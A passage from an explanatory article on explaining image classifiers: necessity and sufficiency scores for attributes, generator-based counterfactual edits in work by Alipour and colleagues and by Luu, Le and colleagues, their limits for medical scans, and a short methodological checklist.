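Suppose 80 scans have the haze and the diagnosis, and removing the haze undoes the diagnosis in 60 of them. The necessity is 60/80, or 0.75. If adding haze to 50 clear, healthy scans produces the diagnosis in 10, the sufficiency is 10/50, or 0.20. The diagnosis usually depends on the haze, but adding haze is rarely enough to produce it. Sufficiency means something different here than in the pixel tests, because the attribute is added to a complete image instead of being shown alone on a fill.

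Alipour and colleagues produce the altered images by training a small network to shift the generator's internal code for an image. The training rewards it for reaching the requested attributes and penalises large shifts. They applied the method to a classifier trained on labels for "attractive", using 200 generated faces and attributes such as baldness, youth and heavy makeup. They also checked the method by explaining a simple model with known weights, and the scores largely agreed with those weights.

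The method has not been tested on medical images. The researchers' assumption that the attributes are independent is a serious limitation for such images, because changing one attribute often changes others. If adding haze also made the heart look larger, the score for haze would include the effect of the larger heart. The probabilities also describe a collection of images, so a doctor can't use them to explain the classifier's answer for one patient.

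When the location is known but the property isn't, the two approaches can be combined. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator to edit only the area that an attribution map highlights. For a photograph of a cat, the maps for "Egyptian cat" and "Persian cat" both highlighted the face. The edited picture had longer, fluffier fur, which the maps couldn't show. But the generator receives the name of the new class as a prompt, so some of that fur may come from what the generator learned about Persian cats, not from what the classifier uses.

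### A short checklist

- Write down the question, the test and the threshold before choosing the units.
- Include the surroundings as units, and use attributes for anything without a boundary.
- Remove random regions of the same size, and remove all the units at once, before starting a search.
- Keep the list short enough to search properly, or say where the search stopped.
- Redraw the units, split the ones in the answer and merge their neighbours. Report every change in the result.
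- Ask several people to name the units without telling them the expected answer.
- Change one property at a time and check that the score moves in a consistent direction.
- Confirm the main finding on photographs that played no part in the search.
- If the explanation is for people, test whether it helps them predict or correct the classifier, and include a group that gets no explanation.
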